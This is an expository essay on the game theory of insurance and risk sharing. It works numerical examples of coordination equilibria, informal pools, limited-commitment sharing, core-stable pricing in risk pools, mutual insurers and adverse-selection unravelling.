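The result changes if uninsured neighbours also benefit. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) studies a general game in which a group of N produces nothing unless at least M members contribute. Above that number, the benefit grows with each contribution and everyone gets an equal share, whether they contributed or not. One case is a three-person boat that needs at least two rowers. Suppose that rowing lowers the rower's own payoff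 by 1 and that, if at least two row, each rower adds 0.8 to the payoff of everyone on board. A person gains 0.6 by rowing if exactly one other rows, loses 0.2 if both others do, and loses 1 if neither does. The replicator equation then has two equilibria between zero and one, an unstable one at 1/2, as before, and a stable one at 5/6. The second is stable because, in a population with more rowers than that, a person does better by resting and letting the other two row.

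A village in which insured households help uninsured ones could end up in a similar state, with most households insured and a minority relying on them. Small populations make this problem worse. Contributors always earn less than non-contributors in the same group, and in a small population much of the copying is between members of the same group. Pacheco and colleagues give an example with no threshold, in which groups have ten members and each unit contributed returns 12 to the group. The giver gets back 1.2, so contributing is profitable, yet it spreads only in populations of more than 55.

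### What moves the tipping point

In the insurance example, fairly small changes move the tipping point a long way.

| Change to the example | Insured share needed for insurance to spread |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Premium of 16 | 30% |
| Premium of 18 | No share is enough |
| Groups of 20 | 31% |
| Members give up only half of each unneeded payout | 83% |
| The index misses a quarter of losses instead of half | Any share is enough |

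The premium matters so much because sharing with one more member adds less than one unit to the policy's value for the others. Raising the premium by one unit can therefore undo the gain from several members joining. At a premium of 18, a fully insured group of ten is worse off than an uninsured one, so full adoption is not the social optimum, at least for groups of that size. Reducing basis risk is the surest way to get insurance started, because a good enough index makes the policy worth buying even if no one else joins.

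Larger groups help here because about seven insured members are enough in a group of any size, and seven is a smaller share of 20 than of ten. But larger groups don't always help. Suppose a group policy goes ahead only if half the group signs, and a household that signs gains 4 if the policy goes ahead and loses 2 in fees and wasted effort if it doesn't. The tipping point is then 33% for groups of ten and 40% for groups of 20. Requiring eight signatures in a group of ten raises that group's tipping point to 65%.

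The amount that members share may be the hardest thing to control. A lucky member with 163 has to give up 80 after learning that they don't need help. Anyone who thinks only of the current season will keep the money. Santos and colleagues conclude that transfers are stable only with additional mechanisms, such as members monitoring one another and excluding those who don't pay. Members therefore face a public-goods problem as well as a coordination problem.

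In *Risk and demand for incomplete insurance*, de Janvry and Sadoulet report laboratory experiments with members of Guatemalan cooperatives. Participants valued group insurance as a better product but strongly disliked insuring as a group. Demand was lower when the group was mixed and when the sharing rule was vague or not binding. *Utility, Risk, and Demand for Incomplete Insurance* (2018), which also studies cooperative members, concludes that group insurance is unlikely to solve the problem of low demand for index products.

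### Why the better equilibrium may lose

Even when everyone would be better off insured, the population may settle on no insurance. The usual explanation is risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players make the choice that has the higher expected payoff if the other player is equally likely to choose either option. In the stag hunt from the first section, the risk-dominant equilibrium was for both players to hunt hare.

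The same test applies to the insurance example. A household that gives each neighbour a 50% chance of insuring should join at a premium of 16 but stay out at 17, because the tipping point at 17 is 64%. Full insurance is the better equilibrium at both premiums, but it passes the test only at 16.

Risk dominance matters most in the long run, if households occasionally change strategy by mistake or out of curiosity. At a premium of 17, about 64% of households would have to take up insurance by chance to move the population away from no insurance, but only 36% would have to drop it to undo full insurance. Both events are rare in a large population, but the second is far more likely. Pacheco and colleagues note that in the classic stag hunt, a population whose members very rarely change strategy at random spends almost all its time at the non-cooperative equilibrium. This result depends on how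 people learn, and under some rules of imitation the population ends up mostly at the better equilibrium.

Selling to whole groups is one way around the problem, since ten households that sign together skip the stage when only three have signed. De Janvry, Dequiedt and Sadoulet (2014) argue for this in *The demand for insurance against common shocks*. They write that when farmers with common interests buy separately, a risk-averse member may find insurance unprofitable unless the others buy it too.

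### Competition from informal pools

So far, the alternative to insurance has been nothing at all. In reality, most farming communities already have some way of helping one another. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic competition in informal risk sharing mechanism versus collective index insurance*, therefore give households three strategies:

- Join an informal pool. Each member puts in 10% of their wealth, and the members who suffer a loss divide the money equally. If nobody has a loss, everyone gets their money back.
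- Buy index insurance and put another 5% of wealth into a separate fund for losses that the index misses.
- Do neither.

The simulated population has 50 households, which form groups of 40. Each household has a one in five chance of a loss in any period. Households tend to copy those with higher payoffs, but occasionally switch at random.

When a loss takes 20% of a household's wealth, most households neither buy index insurance nor join the informal pool. At 50%, most join the pool at every level of basis risk, the probability of a loss without a payout. At 80%, most buy index insurance if basis risk is 0.001, and most join the pool if it is 0.1. At 0.03, the population can settle on either option, depending on households' initial choices. Greater risk aversion increases demand for index insurance when basis risk is low, but favours the informal pool when it is higher.

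Wang and colleagues explain the first result by saying that people can bear small losses alone. That is true of the index policy, which costs 1% of wealth more than its fair premium, while full cover is worth only about 0.3% of wealth more than that premium. The informal pool fails because its payments are too large for small losses. When all 40 households belong, eight have a loss in a typical period, and each of them receives about half of a household's original wealth. For a household that has lost 20%, this payment is so large that the pool makes members' wealth more variable than it would be without any insurance. The same payment almost exactly covers a 50% loss. The informal pool's success at moderate losses therefore depends heavily on the 10% contribution, and a pool that limited payments to actual losses might do better when losses are small.

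A more serious weakness is that the model draws each household's loss independently, so a drought that hits 35 of the 40 households practically never happens. Yet the paper says that informal pools break down in large regional disasters. In the model, larger groups also shift households towards the informal pool because more members make the fund more reliable, but shared droughts would reduce that advantage. The model therefore probably understates the case for index insurance in the situations such insurance is meant to cover.

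### When insurance undermines sharing

Choquette-Levy, Wildemeersch and colleagues (2023), in *Pro-Social Preferences Improve Climate Risk Management in Subsistence Farming Communities*, allow households' incomes to rise and fall together. They base their model on data from the Chitwan district of Nepal and the Borena region of Ethiopia. Each of 100 households decides whether to send someone to work in a city, whether to share farm income in a community pool, and whether to buy index insurance. Migration is worthwhile at every level of risk, so the interesting decisions are whether to share income and whether to buy insurance.

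Sharing can reduce risk only so far when incomes are correlated. If all 100 households pool their whole farm income, the standard deviation of each household's farm income falls to about 60% of its original level when the correlation is 0.35, and to 33% when it is 0.1. Insurance covers much of the remaining risk. In the moderate-risk scenario, households with both sharing and insurance lose on average 60% of what they would lose with neither, and the researchers treat this combination as the social optimum.

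Self-interested households that pool risk don't always buy the insurance that would be best for the group. An insured member pays the whole premium, but the others also benefit because that member has a steadier income to share after a drought. They are therefore tempted to rely on that income instead of buying insurance themselves. This makes buying insurance a contribution to a public good, so introducing it creates a dilemma that the village didn't have before.

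When the chance of drought in a season is no more than about 23%, most households both share and insure. Between about 23% and 40%, they insure but stop sharing. Above 40%, the premium is so high that they drop insurance and go back to sharing, although sharing works worst when droughts are frequent and hit everyone.

In the moderate scenario, even highly altruistic households end up insuring but not sharing, because no household thinks its own decision will make much difference to the others. If households instead decide partly as though others will do what they do, which the paper calls solidarity, the village cycles between different mixtures of strategies. High levels of altruism and solidarity together lead everyone to share and insure. A subsidy of about 15% of the premium would also get at least 90% of self-interested households to do both.

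It is hard to say how well this describes real villages. Choquette-Levy and colleagues know of no farming community in which both forms of protection have been widespread for long. Early data from Ethiopian livestock insurance suggest that transfers between households may increase when insurance arrives, but the studies cover only a year or two, and the model predicts that sharing will decline over a longer period. In the basic model, households can always afford the premium and trust the insurer to pay, whereas many real farmers can't afford it or don't trust the insurer.

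### Households with different risks

The biggest omission in these models is that households may differ in their risk and know it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone as identical is unrealistic. Differences in risk matter less than usual to the insurer, because an index policy pays a farmer on a dry hillside the same as one by the river, even if the first loses more. But the members' own fund pays for actual losses, so adverse selection can arise there.

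The household with 100 might instead belong to a group in which half the members have uncovered losses in 5% of seasons and the other half in 15%, with everything else about their payouts unchanged. In a very large group, the average is still 10%, so the fund balances and every member ends each season with 83. Each member contributes an average of 8 a season, but low-risk members get back only 4 on average, while high-risk members get back 12. Without insurance or sharing, low-risk members would be as well off as with a certain 84.1, so they would rather leave, even though the fund works perfectly and everyone else has joined. If they leave, the fund still collects 8 per member but has to cover 12 per member in losses.

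## When members whose risks are known keep to a full-cover agreement

That fund loses its low-risk members only because it requires the same contribution from everyone. If the group knows each member's risk, it can charge low-risk members an average of 4 a season and high-risk members 12, so that all of them pay in what they get back on average. With full cover, low-risk members end every season with 87 and high-risk members with 79. Going without cover is worth 84.1 to low-risk members and 74.3 to high-risk members, so both types are better off in the pool.

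Charging by risk doesn't guarantee that the agreement will last. A member who has had a good season may refuse to pay, and part of the group may do better by starting its own pool.

### Refusing to pay after a good season

Suppose no court will enforce the agreement and the only penalty for refusing to pay is exclusion. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, studied this as a repeated game between two households. The calculation is simpler for a very large pool, so we start there.

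Each season, a member starts with w and has a chance p of losing L. Once everyone knows who has had a loss, the members without one pay pL each, and these payments leave everyone with w − pL. Anyone who refuses to pay keeps their money that season, but the others never insure them again.

Let δ be the weight that a member gives to next season's utility relative to this season's. It is lower if the member is impatient or if the pool may not last. Refusing to pay brings an immediate gain of

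u(w) − u(w − pL).

In each later season, it costs

u(w − pL) − [(1 − p)u(w) + p u(w − L)].

A cost that recurs every season, starting with the next one, counts δ/(1 − δ) times. Paying is therefore worthwhile if

δ ≥ [u(w) − u(w − pL)] / (p[u(w) − u(w − L)]).

In this example, which leaves out the index policy, members start with 100, may lose 80 and have square-root utility. Half have a 15% chance of a loss and half have a 25% chance. The table compares risk-based payments with everyone paying 16.

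| | Payment after a good season | Lowest δ at which paying is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, risk-based payment | 12 | 0.75 |
| High risk, risk-based payment | 20 | 0.76 |
| Low risk, single payment | 16 | No δ is high enough |
| High risk, single payment | 16 | 0.60 |

If all members pay the same amount, low-risk members would rather be uninsured, so they won't keep to the agreement however patient they are. Low-risk and high-risk members need almost the same patience to keep to it when payments are based on risk.

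If members discount the future only because the pool might end, full cover requires about a 76% chance of another season, so the 60% chance that turned the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt would be too low. At 60%, members who all have a 20% risk could still agree that each lucky member pays about 5 instead of 16, enough to cover part of each loss.

Small groups need much more patience. Suppose two households each have an independent 20% chance of losing 80, and they split whatever they have equally. If only one has a loss, the other has to give it 40, and if both have a loss, neither can help. Equal sharing is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.93. At 0.9, they can keep up a transfer of about 23, and below about 0.83 they can't sustain any sharing. In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) state the general rule that a transfer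 must never be large enough to tempt the giver to break the agreement.

Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024) find in *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond* that partial insurance is generally feasible, and that full insurance is possible when incomes are strongly negatively correlated, so that one household tends to do well when the other does badly. No sharing is also always an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to pay, so even patient households face a coordination game. In the 2026 version, they show that the two households may differ in patience, income distribution and willingness to bear risk, as long as both are patient enough.

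The transfers described so far depend only on this season's incomes, but an agreement can also depend on the past. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments* (2014) describes such a model, which goes back to Kocherlakota. For each combination of incomes, there is a range of divisions that neither household would walk away from. Full risk sharing can last only if the same division falls within every range. If no division does, the lucky household can give less today and receive a larger share later, so the transfer works partly like a loan.

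The temptation to leave helps explain why villages insure only part of their risk. Studies find that village households' consumption follows their own income, which it wouldn't do under full pooling. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall model this temptation in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*. Their model fitted data from three villages in southern India better than models with full insurance, no insurance, or transfers that ignore the past.

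### Leaving together

Exclusion is a weak threat if several members can leave at once. Suppose 100 lucky members of a huge pool refuse to pay their 16 and from then on insure one another. If each has a 20% risk, the new pool leaves each with an average of 84 and a standard deviation of 3.2. They value this about 0.03 less than a certain 84, so each gains 16 now and gives up almost nothing later.

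But after the new pool's first season, the lucky ones among the 100 would face the same temptation and might leave in turn. A plan to break away is a serious threat only if the smaller group would itself stay together.

Bold and Broer, in *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, build this possibility into the model, so that the size of insurance groups depends on which groups can survive. With groups the size of a village, the usual model predicts that consumption reacts more to a rise in income than to a fall, which doesn't match the data. Bold and Broer explain the mismatch by showing that the predicted reactions are equal in small groups, which suggests that households share risk in groups much smaller than a village.

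Collecting payments before the season starts would remove the temptation to refuse to pay after a good one. A member who doesn't pay has no cover that season, and every risk-averse member, however impatient, prefers full cover at a fair premium to no cover. But somebody then has to look after the money. In *Contract Design in Insurance Groups*, Bold and Dercon (2009) studied funeral societies in six Ethiopian villages. Some of these societies collect money only when someone dies, while others build up savings from regular premiums. The paper's calculations show that savings make an agreement harder to enforce, so less cohesive groups do better without them.

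### Dividing the gains so that no subgroup leaves

If members can sign binding agreements, as insurers or governments can, they still have to agree on how to divide the gains. The core is the set of divisions that give every subgroup at least as much as it could get by pooling only among its own members. If a division is outside the core, some subgroup has a reason to leave.

In some games the core is empty, which means every division gives somebody a reason to leave. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) prove in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* that this can't happen in a risk pool under two main conditions. The first is that each member judges a risky loss by a convex risk measure, a dollar amount that reflects dislike of risk. Under such a measure, a mixture of two positions is never judged worse than the average of the two. The second is that members can make fixed cash payments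 to one another, and that a sure extra cost of $1 always counts as exactly $1.

The proof uses averaging. Suppose three members worry that each pair could do better by itself. Each member belongs to two pairs, so we can give each member the average of their positions in the best agreements for those pairs. Together, these averages exactly cover all three members' losses. By convexity, the cost of each averaged position is at most the average cost of the two positions it combines, so the three members' total cost is at most half the combined cost of the three pairs. The total can therefore be divided so that no pair bears more than it would by itself. The same argument works for any overlapping set of subgroups, and by a theorem of Bondareva and Shapley, this is enough for the core to contain at least one division.

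The people from the first section, who have a 10% or 30% chance of losing $100, provide an example of a stable division. If each person values a loss at its expected value plus 0.002 times its variance, then a low-risk person's loss counts as $11.80 alone and a high-risk person's as $34.20, close to the $12 and $34 used earlier. If 50 of each join one pool and their losses are independent, everyone takes on a hundredth of all the losses, and cash payments adjust for the differences in risk. The total cost falls from $2,300 to $2,003.

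If everybody bears an equal cost of $20.03, the agreement fails at once. The 50 low-risk members could leave and insure one another for $10.04 each. In fact, if members of the same type pay the same, the core leaves very little room for bargaining:

- each low-risk member's cost must be between $9.99 and $10.04
- each high-risk member's cost must be between $30.02 and $30.07.

Everyone in a stable pool therefore pays very nearly their own fair premium. Members with very different risks can share one full-cover pool, but low-risk members can't subsidise high-risk ones by more than a cent or so each unless something other than price stops them from leaving.

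The result applies best to organisations. Blier-Wong and Lauzier say their risk measures suit insurers, firms and governments better than households. A poor household may not be able to make the cash payments, and a dollar matters more to it after a bad harvest.

Even when a stable division exists, the members also need a way to agree on one. Ogaku (2025), in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, analyses a procedure called price-and-choose, in which participants set prices for the possible ways of sharing the losses and one of them makes the final choice. If everyone knows everyone's preferences and has committed to the procedure beforehand, its equilibria produce exactly the allocations with the largest total benefit. This holds even if the participants disagree about the probabilities. Without the commitment, a dissatisfied participant could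 leave halfway through.

### Admitting new members

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, through which governments pool their risks from disasters such as hurricanes, has expanded in stages. A new member of a pool can lower the cost of risk for the pool as a whole but still make some existing members worse off.

Blier-Wong and Lauzier call a pricing rule entry-monotone if no existing member loses when someone joins. If an efficient rule has this property for every possible group, it also keeps every group in the core. They focus on two rules that a pool can write into its founding contract without knowing who will join later. The first divides the total cost in fixed proportions, for example in proportion to expected losses. The second imitates a market by charging each member according to how much their loss adds to the swings in the pool's total and crediting them for the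 share of those swings they take on.

In the running example, start with one low-risk and one high-risk member, and let a second low-risk member join.

| | Cost to the first low-risk member | Cost to the high-risk member |
|---|---|---|
| Market rule, before | $10.30 | $32.70 |
| Market rule, after | $10.33 | $31.93 |
| Proportional rule, before | $10.75 | $32.25 |
| Proportional rule, after | $10.52 | $31.56 |

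Under the market rule, the first low-risk member loses three cents because two people now compete to take on part of the high-risk member's risk, and each earns less for doing it. Under the proportional rule, both existing members gain.

The proportional rule can fail too. Suppose people judge a loss by its average over the worse half of outcomes. One member loses $1 if a coin lands heads, and another loses $1 if it lands tails. Together they always lose $1, so each pays 50 cents. A third person who also loses $1 on heads then wants to join. The total loss would be $2 on heads and $1 on tails, which they judge as $2. All three have the same expected loss, so each would pay 67 cents under the proportional rule, and the first two would be worse off. They would be no worse off if the newcomer paid the whole extra dollar.

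Under the proportional rule, nobody loses when someone joins if and only if the pool's cost per dollar of expected loss never rises. This condition holds for identical members with interchangeable losses, and for the low-risk and high-risk people in the running example. The market rule works for a wide class of risk measures when all losses rise and fall together. Averaging doesn't reduce the risk in such a pool, but a newcomer who is better at bearing risk, such as a reinsurer, still lowers the price of cover for the others.

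The Shapley value looks fair but can do badly on this test. It pays each member the average of what they would add to the gains if the members joined in random order. In a five-member example, Blier-Wong and Lauzier found that it hurt at least one existing member in 116 of the 120 possible joining orders.

### Large mutual insurers

A mutual insurance company belongs to its policyholders, who share its surplus or deficit. Mutuals collect about 26% of the world's insurance premiums, according to *Mean Field Analysis of Mutual Insurance Market* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper models a mutual whose members are organisations, each deciding what share of its losses to insure. Members fall into classes with different risks and premiums.

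With thousands of members, nobody can keep track of what each of the others does. A mean-field game simplifies the problem by letting each member respond only to averages, which no single member can noticeably change. In equilibrium, the members' best choices produce the averages they expected. Li and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium if the effect of the others on each member is moderate. Under that condition, this mutual doesn't have the second equilibrium, with little or no insurance, that a coordination game would have. Cohen, He and Liu (2026), in *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence*, study an outside insurer whose clients depend on one another's precautions but can't see them. Their proof of a unique equilibrium similarly requires that dependence to be weak.

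A unique equilibrium can still be inefficient. Li and colleagues don't compare their equilibrium with the social optimum, but their rule for sharing the surplus gives members a reason to buy too little cover. The premium includes a charge on top of expected claims. In the paper's main example, management uses a tenth of this charge and the rest returns to members as surplus. A member's share of the surplus depends on their class, not on how much cover they bought.

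Suppose a policy carries an extra charge of $10 above its expected claims. A member who drops the policy saves the $10, and their dividend hardly changes. If every member drops it, each saves $10 but loses $9 in dividends. The policy costs the group only $1 more than expected claims, but each member decides as if it cost $10 more. The mutual therefore has a public-goods problem even though every member pays a risk-based premium. It could remove the problem by paying dividends in proportion to the cover bought, for much the same reason that contribution-based cover raised payments in the laboratory.

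In most of the paper's simulations, members insure less than half of their losses. This is weak evidence about real mutuals, because the main version of the model assumes that members dislike buying much more than a tenth of the average cover in their class. Comparisons between simulations are more informative. Members with steadier losses initially bought about 2% more cover when the share of members with volatile losses rose from 50% to 80%, and about 2% less when it fell to 20%. The mix of risks had little effect on demand and didn't drive the steadier members out.

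Armstrong (2026), in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*, reaches a more favourable result by letting members choose their contracts. They may sign any contracts, however long, as long as no group of members in the same state, for example with the same age, health and wealth, could do better by breaking its contracts and working together. Armstrong proves that as the pool grows, this condition leaves only one possible level of utility for each member, which is therefore also the best that each member can get from an agreement that no such group would gain by breaking.

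In a huge pool, each group of members in the same state is large enough to insure itself almost perfectly. A group will leave if the pool offers it less than it could get alone, so every group must get at least that much, and nothing is left over to give any group more. The 100-member pool already comes close to this result, leaving about five cents to bargain over in each low-risk member's cost. With 10,000 members, that amount shrinks to about a twentieth of a cent.

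A modified tontine is enough to reach this outcome. In a traditional tontine, members put money into a common fund, and the survivors receive the shares of those who die. Armstrong's version covers any risk that strikes members independently, and each contract lasts only one period. Members pay into the fund before anyone knows who will be lucky, so lucky members can't withhold their contributions.

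Longer contracts add nothing in the limit. A one-period contract can also provide the protection people often want against becoming a high risk later. If someone has a 5% chance of seeing next year's fair premium rise from $10 to $30, they can pay $1 now for a contract that pays them $20 if the premium rises.

The theorem requires that members care only about their own outcomes, always want more money, and have preferences that are consistent over time, and that the horizon is finite. Most importantly for farmers, it also requires that members share no risk they can't insure elsewhere. If a drought can hit everyone and no outside insurer covers it, longer agreements between members may still be valuable. Compulsory schemes also fall outside the theorem, because their members can't leave.

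Under those conditions, full cover of individual risks remains stable however much members differ in age, health or exposure to loss, provided that the fund can observe those differences and charge for them.

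## How private knowledge of risk changes the game

Members can often observe differences in risk that the fund can't. The fund then has to charge everyone who joins the same premium, and the size of that premium depends on who else joins.

Suppose each of 100 people may lose 100. Low-risk people have a 10% chance of the loss and high-risk people have a 60% chance. Each person values full cover at their expected loss plus 0.01 times the variance of the loss. For someone whose chance of loss is p, the variance is 10,000 × p(1 − p).

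| | Expected cost | Willingness to pay | Benefit of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| High risk | 60 | 84 | 24 |

Everyone who joins pays the same premium, which equals the average expected cost of those who join. An outside insurer bears any difference between expected and actual claims, so members need to consider only the premium.

If nobody knew their own risk, joining would be a dominant strategy. With 90 low risks and 10 high risks, the premium would be 15 no matter how many people joined, and cover would be worth 27.75 to each person.

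Once people know their risk, only the low risks have a difficult decision. Joining is still dominant for the high risks, because cover is worth 84 to them and even the worst pool, which contains only high risks, charges 60.

### When low risks join and when they stay out

If n low risks join the 10 high risks, the premium is

(600 + 10n)/(n + 10) = 10 + 500/(n + 10).

When all 90 low risks join, each pays 15 for cover worth 19 to them, so none wants to leave. When none joins, the high risks pay 60. A single low risk who joined would bring the premium down only to 55.45, almost three times what cover is worth to a low risk. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both are stable, since a few people changing their minds wouldn't give the others a reason to follow.

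A low risk gains from joining only if the premium is below 19. The premium is 19.09 with 45 low risks in the pool and 18.93 with 46, so the critical mass is 46 low risks. The 90 low risks are playing a stag hunt, in which they get cheap cover only if enough of them join. A low risk who thinks each of the others is equally likely to join or stay out expects a premium of about 19.08, and so narrowly prefers to stay out.

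Now suppose there are 80 low risks and 20 high risks. A pool of everyone costs 20 per person, but the low risks are willing to pay at most 19. Since 20 is the lowest premium they could face, staying out is their dominant strategy. The only equilibrium is a pool of the 20 high risks, who pay 60 each. Believable promises to join wouldn't help, because even if all 80 low risks joined, each would be worse off than without insurance.

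The table shows how the game changes with the number of high risks. Each total is the combined benefit of cover to everyone who has it.

| High risks among the 100 | Premium if everyone joins | Low risks needed | Total benefit if everyone joins | Total benefit if only high risks join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.50 | 23 of 95 | 975 | 120 |
| 10 | 15.00 | 46 of 90 | 1,050 | 240 |
| 17 | 18.50 | 78 of 83 | 1,155 | 408 |
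| 20 | 20.00 | No number is enough | 1,200 | 480 |

The full pool is an equilibrium only if it has at least 4.56 low risks for every high risk, which means high risks can make up at most 18% of the population. At exactly 18%, the premium is 19 and low risks are indifferent to joining.

In the population with 20 high risks, the full premium is only 1 more than low risks will pay, but that is enough to keep them out, and the total benefit falls from 1,200 to 480. If the high risks paid 28 each and the low risks 18, the pool would break even with everyone in it, and everyone would be better off than in the equilibrium. But this requires the high risks to identify themselves, and each would save 10 by claiming to be a low risk.

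### What a low-risk member gives the others

Suppose that a pool just breaks even and one more low risk joins. That person pays the new premium and adds 10 to expected claims. Whatever they pay above 10 reduces what the other members have to pay, so the others gain exactly the premium minus the newcomer's own expected cost. With 10 high risks in the pool, the gains are:

| Low risk who joins | New premium | Gain to the person joining | Gain to the other members together |
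|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 55.45 | −36.45 | 45.45 |
| 10th | 35.00 | −16.00 | 25.00 |
| 30th | 22.50 | −3.50 | 12.50 |
| 46th | 18.93 | 0.07 | 8.93 |
| 90th | 15.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The two gains always add up to 9, the benefit of covering a low risk. The early joiners are like Ledyard's students, who lost money on every dollar they put in the envelope while the group gained. From the 46th on, each joiner gains personally, and the others still benefit without paying for it. The coordination game therefore contains a public-goods problem, which stops mattering once enough people have joined.

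In the population with 20 high risks, even the 80th low risk to join would lose 1 while giving the others 10. If all the low risks joined, each would be worse off by 1, because the gain would go to the high risks. They therefore have no reason to want an agreement among themselves, unlike Ledyard's students, who would have been richer if they had all given.

*Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) describes the same gap from the insurer's side. An insurer that sells one more policy at the going premium can't tell which of the willing buyers it will get, so it expects the new customer to cost as much as the average buyer. A person who would start buying if the premium fell slightly costs less to insure than the average buyer. The difference is an externality, an effect on other people that the price leaves out.

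Premiums matched to risk would remove the externality. Everyone in all the populations above would buy insurance if low risks paid 10 and high risks paid 60. Nobody would be worse off than in a pool of high risks alone, and each low risk would gain 9. The total benefit would be the same as in a full pool at a premium of 15, but each high risk would pay 45 more.

Matching premiums only partly to risk can do harm. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three types of people:

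| Share of population | Sex | Expected cost | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Men | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | Women | 5 | 20 |
| 30% | Men | 4 | 7.50 |

At a single premium of 6.20, everyone buys. If insurers may charge men and women differently, women pay 5, but insurers would have to charge men 8 to cover all of them. At that price the low-risk men drop out, although cover is worth more to them than it costs to insure them. Pricing by sex is sure to help only if people know no more about their risk than their sex reveals.

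### The average-cost and willingness-to-pay curves

Real populations have many levels of risk, but two curves are enough to find the equilibria. *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices* (Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen, 2010) showed how to estimate such curves from data. *How Initial Conditions Can Have Permanent Effects* (Scheuer and Smetters, 2018) uses them to study markets with more than one possible equilibrium.

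We can rank people by their chance π of losing L. For each π, we can consider the case where everyone with at least that chance buys full cover.

- The average-cost curve is L times the average chance of loss among those buyers.
- The willingness-to-pay curve is the highest premium V that the lowest-risk buyer would accept. For someone with wealth w, it solves u(w − V) = πu(w − L) + (1 − π)u(w).

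Both curves rise with π. Where they cross, the premium that covers the pool's costs is the most that its lowest-risk member will pay. Everyone with a higher risk wants to buy and everyone with a lower risk does not, so the crossing is an equilibrium. A full pool is also an equilibrium if willingness to pay exceeds average cost at the lowest risk in the population. This assumes that insurers are price takers that know only the average cost of their current customers and set the premium to match it.

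Suppose that people's chances π of losing 100 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that they value cover as before. Willingness to pay is 100π + 100π(1 − π), and the average cost of covering everyone whose risk is at least π is 50(1 + π). The curves cross at π = 1/2, where both equal 75. At that premium, only the riskier half of the population buys. People in the safer half also value cover at more than it costs to insure them, and leaving them out loses exactly half of the total benefit.

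The curves also meet at π = 1, because someone who is certain to lose 100 costs 100 and will pay 100. Complete unravelling is the case in which they meet only there. This happens in the same population if people are half as risk-averse and add only 0.005 times the variance. Suppose the insurer starts by charging the average cost of the whole population, and then keeps raising the premium to the average cost of those who stayed:

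| Premium | Share of people who buy | Average cost of those buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 62% | 69.1 |
| 69.1 | 43% | 78.4 |
| 78.4 | 33% | 83.7 |
| 83.7 | 26% | 87.1 |

The premium keeps rising towards 100 and the pool shrinks towards nothing, even though everyone whose loss is neither impossible nor certain would gladly pay more than their own expected cost for insurance.

Economists use "unraveling" both for this outcome and for another, in which insurers compete over contract terms and no set of contracts is an equilibrium. Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, shows that the two can't happen in the same market.

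New Jersey's market for people who buy their own health insurance may have partly unravelled in Akerlof's sense. In 1993 the state began restricting how far premiums could vary with age and health. Scheuer and Smetters, drawing on work by Monheit and colleagues, report that enrolment fell from 186,130 at the end of 1995 to 84,968 at the end of 2001, while premiums rose by 200% to 300%. These figures are what one would expect if the healthier members were leaving, though rising medical costs or more jobs with health insurance could also have reduced enrolment.

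### When the curves cross more than once

With evenly spread risks, the curves cross at most once below the top. They cross more than once in the population of 90 low risks and 10 high risks because the 90 all have the same risk. As these people enter the pool, they pull the average down a long way while their willingness to pay stays at 19.

Scheuer and Smetters prove that there are at least three equilibria under two conditions. Nearly everyone's risk must lie within a narrow range, and willingness to pay must fall faster than average cost as one moves down from the top risk. Close to the top, average cost falls at a rate of L/2, because the average of a thin slice of people moves half as fast as its lower edge. Differentiating the equation for V at π = 1 gives the slope of the other curve, so the condition is

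[u(w) − u(w − L)] / u′(w − L) > L/2.

The condition holds if people aren't too risk-averse or the loss isn't too large. For someone with logarithmic utility, the loss has to be less than about 71% of their wealth. When the condition fails, bankruptcy can have the same effect, because people who can't lose more than they own won't pay the full expected cost of a bill much larger than their savings. This lowers willingness to pay among the highest-risk people.

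When there are exactly three equilibria, the middle one is unstable, like the tipping point at 46 low risks. A market can have two stable equilibria only if an unstable one lies between them, so a market with only two crossings can't get stuck at the worse one.

To see whether this could happen in practice, Scheuer and Smetters sorted Americans aged 18 to 64 by their medical spending in 2010. The average was $3,844 for everyone, $7,476 for the costliest half and $38,147 for the costliest 5%. They then calculated willingness to pay at different levels of relative risk aversion, a standard measure that equals 1 for logarithmic utility and rises as people dislike risk more. With wealth set at the median household's net worth:

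- at 3, only the costliest 5% buy
- at 4, there are two stable equilibria, one with the costliest 5% and one with between 20% and 25% of people
- at 5, slightly more than half of people buy.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Among people without insurance, whose wealth the researchers put at half the median, two stable equilibria appear at a risk aversion of 1.5. When the researchers counted only savings that people can easily spend, the better equilibrium at a risk aversion of 3 included everyone.

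The calculation probably overstates adverse selection. It assumes people know in advance which spending band they will fall into, but many of the costliest 5% must be there because of an accident or a sudden illness. If people could foresee less of their spending, the average-cost curve would be flatter and larger pools would survive. Still, medical spending is concentrated enough that several equilibria are a real possibility.

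### Why every buyer prefers the larger pool

When a market has several equilibria, the one with the most members is best for everyone who buys in it. Its premium is the lowest because its pool includes people with lower risks. Anyone who would also have bought in a smaller pool pays less for the same cover. People who buy only in the larger pool could have stayed out, so they must prefer to buy insurance at its premium. People who buy in neither are unaffected, and insurers break even in both.

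With 90 low-risk people, moving from the small pool to the full one saves each high-risk person 45 and leaves each low-risk person 4 better off. Scheuer and Smetters describe the worse equilibrium as a coordination failure in which few people buy because the premium is high, and the premium is high because only the riskiest buy. An insurer that knew both curves could escape this equilibrium by cutting its premium to just above 15 and winning the whole market, so the outcome depends partly on how insurers set premiums.

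The ranking applies only to equilibria. With 20 high risks, the full pool isn't an equilibrium, and low risks would be worse off in it. The best equilibrium can also be far from the social optimum. In the evenly spread population, that equilibrium leaves half the people uninsured, and no single premium could attract them without an insurer losing money.
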